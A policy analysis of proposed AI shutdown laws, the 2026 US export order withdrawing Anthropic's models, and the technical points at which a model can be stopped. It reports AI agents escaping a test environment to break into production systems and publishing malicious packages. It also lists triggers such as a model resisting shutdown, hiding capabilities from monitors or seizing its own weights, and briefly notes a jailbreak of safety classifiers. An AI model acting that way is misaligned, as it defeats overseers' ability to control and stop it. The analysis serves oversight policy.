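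When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework, which includes moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary only has to consider the framework, so the final rules could omit the backup and the earlier version. The bill also lacks the regular exercises and secure communication line in the British proposals, and it does not require developers to find out which of their customers run essential services.

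Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. That deadline may be reasonable for an investigation, but it is far too slow for an emergency power that the Secretary can use only after finding out that something has gone wrong.

### The events that allow an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these events had occurred outside structured testing:

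- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

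The examples of loss of control include a model disobeying an instruction in a setting related to critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (its trained parameters).

These events differ greatly in seriousness. Only the test based on deaths and damage requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the order power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. A model that hides one action from a monitoring tool meets the definition even if no harm results. A large developer's models handle so many requests that a Secretary who wanted grounds for an order could probably find some. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

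In other ways the list is too narrow. The incident must already have happened, so a credible warning that a model is about to attack a grid would not be enough. The list also may not cover criminal use. If a criminal tells a model to break into a power company and it obeys, the model is pursuing a goal that its user intended. The government could argue that the developer never intended it, but the bill does not define "operator" or specify whose intention matters when the developer's and the user's differ.

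*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as addressing both the Hugging Face incident and the June case, in which the Commerce Department used an export law against two Anthropic models. It is far from clear that the bill would have applied to either. In June the government was concerned about what the models could do, and under the bill an advanced hacking capability is not a covered incident unless the model conceals it or another event on the bill's list occurs.

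Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could sensibly reply that once the agents escaped the controlled environment, their conduct was no longer part of testing. But the lawyers would also have to show that an unreleased model was part of the technology OpenAI offered to customers. Congress could settle both points by adding a sentence or two to the bill, and it would be strange not to, since the bill's sponsors use this incident to promote it.

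### Who decides, and how long an order lasts

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Neither could veto the order. The bill gives no role to the Department of Energy, which has the federal emergency powers over electricity, or to the operators that depend on the model. It requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order.

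The company that receives an order would carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developer's servers, so the department could order containment but could not intervene directly. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, by inspecting the site if necessary. The grid company might hear about the order only after it had taken effect, because the bill does not require advance notice.

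A Secretary could apparently issue orders from the day the bill became law, without waiting for the new rules, because the bill contains its own initial definitions. Britain's new clause 12, by contrast, would have given ministers no such power until they had made regulations.

The bill does not set a time limit on a Kill Switch order or say what must happen before the order ends. Orders in a grid security emergency, by contrast, have a 15-day limit. The omission is serious because a Kill Switch order could stay in force for months after the developer had fixed the fault, unless the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside.

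The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Only the company that received the order would have these rights, so a hospital or grid company that lost a working model would have to find another legal route. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

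After notice and the opportunity for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for violating the emergency provisions. A year of fines at the higher rate would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but a developer with revenue well above $7.3 billion might lose more by shutting down than by paying. A lawsuit is probably the stronger threat, because the Secretary could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk punishment for contempt.

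Under one exception, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a missing record, but as written, it could also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism fails when the Secretary orders its use.

### Being able to stop a model and having to stop it

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their models and would give the government the power to order them to do so. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, includes only the first requirement. Kennedy told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, and that the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

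A duty to build shutdown controls would be useful even if the government had no power to order a shutdown. Any company that hosts a model can already turn off its servers, but it may not have built narrower controls. Suppose the grid company's developer can only stop the model for every customer at once. Neither the developer nor the government could then protect the batteries without also cutting off hospitals and banks. A good capability rule would force the developer to build and test narrower controls before anybody needs them.

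The power matters when the company can stop the model but does not want to, perhaps because it disagrees about the danger or would lose a lot of money. Kennedy's bill would not help in that case, but no official could use it to stop a model for a bad reason.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. Going by that description, respondents supported the duty on companies, but the poll provides little evidence about whether they want Homeland Security to give the orders.

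On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay.

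Paul's objection is mostly about scope, and clear thresholds would answer much of it. The Kill Switch Act's two financial tests would exclude nearly all prescription software, though they would still cover a large model on which such software relied. Kennedy considered his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Paul's objection blocked only the fast route, so the newspaper overstated its effect when it wrote that he had killed the bill. The Senate could still have taken the bill up in the ordinary way. There is also a House version, and by 5 December there was no report that either chamber had passed the measure.

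### Finding agents on an operator's own network

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations that might be attacked. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want businesses and federal agencies to be able to detect dangerous AI agents on their own networks and stop them before they do damage, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office.

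The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, would develop the methods. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that NIST's guidelines would cover how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that falls within accepted uses. Neither account describes a government power to order a shutdown.

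This approach has a large advantage over the other two bills, because an operator that can identify an unfamiliar agent and cut its connection doesn't need to know who developed the model or whether the developer will help. But guidelines protect only the organisations that follow them, and a small water company may not have the staff to do so.

Gottheimer's office announced the bill's introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced without formally introducing. There was no report of a vote on it by 5 December.

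### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

A broader US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a different power. According to WLRN, the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Disobeying would carry civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also create a system of independent audits for AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925.

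An imminent risk can justify action before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act does not allow. A power over development might also cover an internal research model. It would be less suited to a faulty model already in use at a grid company, unless "development" includes supplying a finished model.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that Trahan had published an outline of the new version but no bill text.

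Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Their position should improve in January, when Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership and Democrats will control both chambers. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

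A new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he and the leading AI companies signed a largely voluntary accord in September. A kill switch is among the proposals under discussion. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill.

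### California and Montana

California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement two years before the federal bills. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that used a very large amount of computing and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled, taking into account the disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but the bill did not let the governor order a shutdown.

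Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms apply to the Kill Switch Act, which has its own $100 million threshold.

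A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. The law does not require a shutdown capability. In September 2026 he ordered a study of an emergency stop, but the study does not give the state power to stop a model. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide what to do with the findings.

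Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state law requiring them to build better controls would probably benefit customers everywhere. The FRONTIER Act could limit such laws because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that give more protection.

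Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, regulates the operator. A company using AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, must write a risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The original bill would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators replaced that requirement with the duty to write a policy. Some descriptions of the law still include the shutdown requirement.

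Most of the Montana law protects computing from government interference. State and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computers must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Protecting a power grid from an imminent blackout would surely count as such an interest, but officials would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

### Two faults at an American grid company

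This example moves the British scenario to Pennsylvania, with the same faulty update on a January evening and a blackout expected at seven. The model is large enough for the Kill Switch Act to cover it, and its developer earns several billion dollars a year from the model.

At five o'clock the Secretary of Homeland Security might have no lawful basis for an order. The model has not concealed anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody has died. It is pursuing the goal its operator gave it, but doing so badly. The Secretary might have a basis if the company had told the model to keep the batteries at least half full until the peak, because it would then be disobeying an instruction in a critical infrastructure setting. Lawyers could still argue about whether disobedience alone is enough or whether the model must also have an unintended goal. If the blackout came and caused $100 million in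 damage, the Secretary would clearly have the power, but a few hours too late to prevent the outage.

If the Secretary did find a covered incident, one order to the developer could protect all forty operators, whichever data centre the model was running in, and the order could be limited to battery requests. The list of possible actions is open-ended, so the Secretary could probably tell the developer to restore the previous version instead. It would still be quickest for the grid company to phone the developer, and the capability rules would make it more likely that the developer had the right control ready. Kennedy's bill could provide the same benefit if its rules required anything more precise than a single off switch.

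Suppose the grid company runs a small open-weight model on its own server, and the model makes the same mistake. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because the model cost far less than $100 million to develop and the grid company does not sell access to it. The Secretary could revise the definitions, and would have to consider how companies make their models' weights available. But extending a law about large AI suppliers to cover one of their customers would invite a lawsuit. Even an order to the original developer would not affect the grid company's copy.

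Kennedy's bill would probably not help either, since it concerns companies that sell advanced models. The Stop Rogue AI Act might help, because good monitoring could reveal the program's unusual battery requests, whichever model it used. The engineers would then have to remove the battery tool themselves, which they can do without a new law.

Lieu has said that the bill is urgent because closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). That is a fair reason to start with closed-weight models, but the open-weight problem would need another law.

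### The gaps in federal law

| Gap in federal law | What the bills would do |
|---|---|
| No clear power to make an American developer stop a model used at home | The Kill Switch Act would create one for the largest hosted models, after an incident |
| No general duty on developers to be able to stop their models | The Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act would each create one |
| No general power to act on a serious danger before an incident | The FRONTIER Act would allow it for AI development if a catastrophe were imminent |
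| No common method for finding unknown agents on an operator's network | The Stop Rogue AI Act would provide guidelines |
| No power designed for small models, or for open-weight copies that operators run themselves | None of the bills would create one |
| No general duty on operators to be able to disconnect a model and continue without it | None of the bills is reported to create one |

The missing duty on operators to keep a tested fallback may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. CISA and its partners already advise operators to have one, and Montana's original bill included part of such a rule. The duty would have helped in both Pennsylvania cases, regardless of who developed the model. It would also reduce the harm from a Kill Switch order, because a grid company with a tested fallback could continue supplying electricity after losing its model.

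## What happened when the US government cut off access to named models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Some American organisations regained one of them after two weeks, and general access returned on 1 July. This is the closest the US government has come to switching off a leading AI model, and it used an export law rather than the powers proposed in bills before Congress.

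Neither model had malfunctioned or attacked anybody, and no essential service was in danger, so the case is much better evidence of how officials act when they fear misuse than of how a shutdown would go during a blackout.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling cyber attacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

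Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with senior officials over about 24 hours, according to Politico reporting summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

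Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

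Anthropic understood the order to take effect immediately, while Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Even 90 minutes would have been too short to build a reliable nationality check. Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its older ones running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. American citizens could lawfully have kept their access.

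In London it was 10.21 on a Friday night. A British grid company that had connected Fable to its batteries would have had to start its fallback over a weekend, with no notice.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with the company's.

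In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, recalling widely used products for that reason would stop all new releases by the leading developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

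Anthropic later tested its argument. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

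These accounts can both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

The lack of written reasons also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but if the government had published a technical finding, outsiders could have checked it.

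### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because Lutnick restricted users from every foreign country, including allies such as Britain.

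It is also doubtful that someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable is not a release, because users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

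The government could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that certain outputs, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. That argument would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

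No court is known to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). No ruling had been reported by 5 December. The government withdrew the order a week after the filing, which may have left the judge with little to decide. Anthropic is not reported to have sued over this order.

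*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a letter to Lutnick from four members of Congress from both parties, including Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation process that the law on emerging technologies requires, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The Department of Energy therefore had no formal say, although it normally helps review export licences and knows more about the electricity system than the Commerce Department does.

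### How access returned

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

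Officials could have exempted infrastructure defenders in the first letter, but the exemption took two weeks to arrange. Mythos had few users, and Anthropic already knew which organisations they were. The main obstacle was probably those organisations' foreign employees, whom the second letter expressly covered. The delay in exempting Anthropic's own foreign staff was also hard to justify, since it risked excluding some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

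In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these as commitments, and it is unclear whether Lutnick made any of them a condition of lifting the order.

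Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about when a system may restart. The restoration of access in June had sensible features, including a specific repair, outside testing and early access for users with important defensive work. But the members of Congress had to ask what the criteria were while the models were still off, which suggests that customers had little basis for planning.

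### Who felt the loss

The best evidence that the order affected infrastructure organisations is the exemption of 26 June, because the government is unlikely to have restored their access first if losing it did not matter. But there is no public count of the operators that lost a model, the hours they spent replacing it, or the weaknesses they failed to fix in the meantime. There are also no reports of power, water or hospital outages caused by the withdrawal.

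The evidence on how the order affected security teams is mostly expert opinion. The R Street Institute, which opposed the order, quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought the questions were ones defenders would normally ask. She called the government's response an "own goal" if its aim was national defence. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, also argues that the order hurt defenders. This is plausible, because a model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to whoever has to repair them. But defenders could still use older models, and nobody has measured how much the order slowed them.

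Ordinary businesses could lose access to a model they had not chosen to use. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some systems automatically adopt a developer's latest model. It advised companies to check the model names, routing rules and fallbacks in their software. An operator that had approved an older Claude model months before could have found on 12 June that its program had switched to Fable three days earlier.

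The models' short time on the market probably limited the damage. Few operators would have redesigned an essential process around a model in three days, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained available as a substitute. The disruption could have been much worse if the government had restricted a model that operators had relied on for two years.

Users abroad lost access along with Americans. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that Washington had treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as equally dangerous. Chi Onwurah raised the episode in the Commons four days later, and in Britain it became an argument about dependence on foreign technology. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but Lutnick's order made no general exception for allies.

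IAPP doubts that the Trump administration meant to cut off Europe, and thinks the focus on foreigners probably came from using the only legal tool immediately available. That seems right, since Americans lost access to the models too. But a British hospital whose software had stopped working would face the same problem whatever the administration intended.

### The exclusion of Anthropic as a government supplier

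The earlier dispute was about what the US military could do with Claude. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree and said that if it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model.

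On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and on 3 March the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

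The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". There is no public measure of how much the abrupt withdrawals harmed the agencies. The Department of War, which used Claude in more sensitive work, gave itself 180 days to remove it.

The department said it feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department or its contractors had installed it. An emergency order to Anthropic would therefore have been as useless against those copies as against an open-weight model.

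Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, six months after the President's announcement. The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law Hegseth used concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The judge also found no sign that he had considered a milder measure. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, and one told the company on 4 March that they were "very close".

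But Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even if the developer had good motives.

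The second ruling lets the Department of War keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in the department's work. It does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to leave contractors exposed to disruption.

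### The limits on OpenAI's models

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos.

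Officials approved customers case by case, according to reporting relayed by TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Their criteria were unclear. OpenAI objected to making case-by-case approval the usual way to release models. After CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, the company announced a public launch for 9 July.

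A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but the White House rejected that description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who said "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June expressly avoids compulsory licensing.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models off the market. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. A request backed by such a warning has some of the force of an order, but gives the company no formal decision to challenge in court.

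The arrangement continued after the summer. OpenAI let the government review its Astra model before release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process voluntary and productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The framework lets officials have a model for up to 30 days, though the White House had not published it when Altman spoke in September. Such a review could find a dangerous ability before any operator depended on the model, but it would not stop a model already running in a control room.

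### A purchasing ban, an export restriction and a shutdown

These measures had different purposes, and only the June order led to the withdrawal of a publicly available model. The table compares them with the kind of emergency shutdown order proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | Exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier | June export order | Limits on GPT-5.6 | Proposed emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
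| Aim | Stop the government and its contractors using a supplier | Keep a technology from foreign nationals | Test a model before wide release | Contain a model after a serious incident |
| Form | Binding order | Binding order | Request | Binding order |
| Private American grid company | Unaffected, unless it does military work | Lost the models, though the order did not require this | Had to wait for a new model | Could lose the model or some of its functions |
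| British grid company | Unaffected, unless it does US military work | Lost the models | Had to wait for a new model | Could lose the model if the developer stopped it everywhere |
| Challenge | Two court cases, with opposite results | Customer lawsuit, with no reported ruling | No formal decision to challenge | Reconsideration and appeal for the developer only |

An emergency power has to deal with both removing hosted models and getting models out of organisations' own systems. The June order is strong evidence that a government can remove a hosted model within hours if the developer obeys. Removing a model from an organisation's own systems without disrupting its work can take much longer, as the military's 180-day timetable for removing Claude shows.

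Lutnick wanted to exclude one group of users, but Anthropic lacked the controls to do that and could only exclude everybody. The account-level controls in the Kill Switch Act might have let known American infrastructure customers keep access. They would not have been enough on their own, because the grid company's account does not show the nationality of each engineer who uses it.

Courts helped little in June because the dispute ended before any known ruling. In the supplier cases, courts issued detailed judgments, but only after six or seven months. Even a fast lawsuit takes too long for an operator that has just lost access to a model. Its practical remedy is an exemption or a quick official review, and the June letter gave operators no published way to get either.

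These cases cannot show whether an emergency order would protect a failing grid. No engineer had to move live equipment to a fallback while demand was rising, and no model resisted or kept acting after its developer withdrew it. Officials also never had to weigh the danger of leaving a model running against that of stopping it mid-task.

The June order might not work as a shutdown a second time. It stopped Fable in the United States only because Anthropic could not verify nationality. If the company builds a reliable check, the same order would leave American grid companies connected and disconnect British ones. In the January example, the order would not stop the faulty model in Pennsylvania, and it could cut off a working model in Britain just before the evening peak.

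## Would a shutdown order stop the model?

A shutdown order would probably stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers, if the developer obeyed. An order would be less likely to stop a model that several companies run, and no order could reach every copy of an open-weight model.

A shutdown order cannot take effect until somebody notices the problem. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents compromised the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A technology executive writing in TechRadar describes another case from May, when more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public library of software components. Researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The executive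 argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented this, and that being able to revoke an agent's access to one particular system would have helped more.

### Six places to stop a model

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sort shutdown measures into levels, from physical hardware up to the software and communications links a model acts through. They call whoever has technical control of a level its "intervention owner". The intervention owner may not be the technology's developer or owner, so an official may have to find an unfamiliar company and reach the right engineer there at night.

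The table applies this approach to the grid company's hosted model. The times are rough estimates for staff who know what to do and exclude the time to detect the problem and issue an order.

| Place | Who must act | How quickly | How precisely | What would defeat the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | Grid company | Seconds to minutes | One tool or credential | Instructions already sent, or credentials nobody knows about |
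| Developer's service | Developer | Minutes to hours | One account, type of request or version, if the controls exist | Refusal, or copies the developer does not control |
| Host | Cloud company or data centre | Minutes to hours | One customer's machines, if staff can identify them | Automatic transfer to another site |
| Chips | Whoever runs the machines | Minutes for staff on site | One chip or a whole cluster | Other chips that can run the same model |
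| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Hours or longer | One address or a whole site | Any connection that officials miss |
| Electricity supply | Utility or grid operator | Minutes physically, much longer legally | Usually a whole site | Backup power |

The operator can act fastest and do the least damage, but stopping the agent's program may not be enough. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and break the link between an agent and the servers that run its model, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The article adds that halting a payment agent may not cancel a payment it has already sent. Similarly, if a model instructs batteries at five o'clock to discharge for half an hour and an engineer removes its access five minutes later, the batteries will keep discharging unless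 someone cancels the instruction.

The developer can protect many operators at once. After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automation could prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. But a false alarm could then cut off a working service, which matters much more when a grid company depends on the model than when the model is part of an internal experiment.

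A hosting company's control over a model depends on what the company rents out. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer's account or virtual machines from its own console. A colocation company, which rents out space and power for other people's computers, may have no access to the software, in which case it can only unplug the equipment.

A host's staff can already turn off individual machines, but controls built into the chips are much less mature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technological obstacle to controls at the data-centre level, including kill switches for chips. It gave its lowest readiness grade, for technology without a working prototype, to monitoring or restricting AI through secure hardware features. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level product designed to monitor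 agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. IT Brew presents Sentry as a defence for organisations' own IT staff, which is very different from a switch that a minister could operate.

Disconnecting the network leaves the machines running, so investigators can still examine them. This works well when the grid company blocks its own connection to the developer. Isolating a whole data centre against its operator's wishes is harder, because a large site may have links through several carriers, and one remaining link can be enough to keep the model online.

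### The Brown University study of cutting the power

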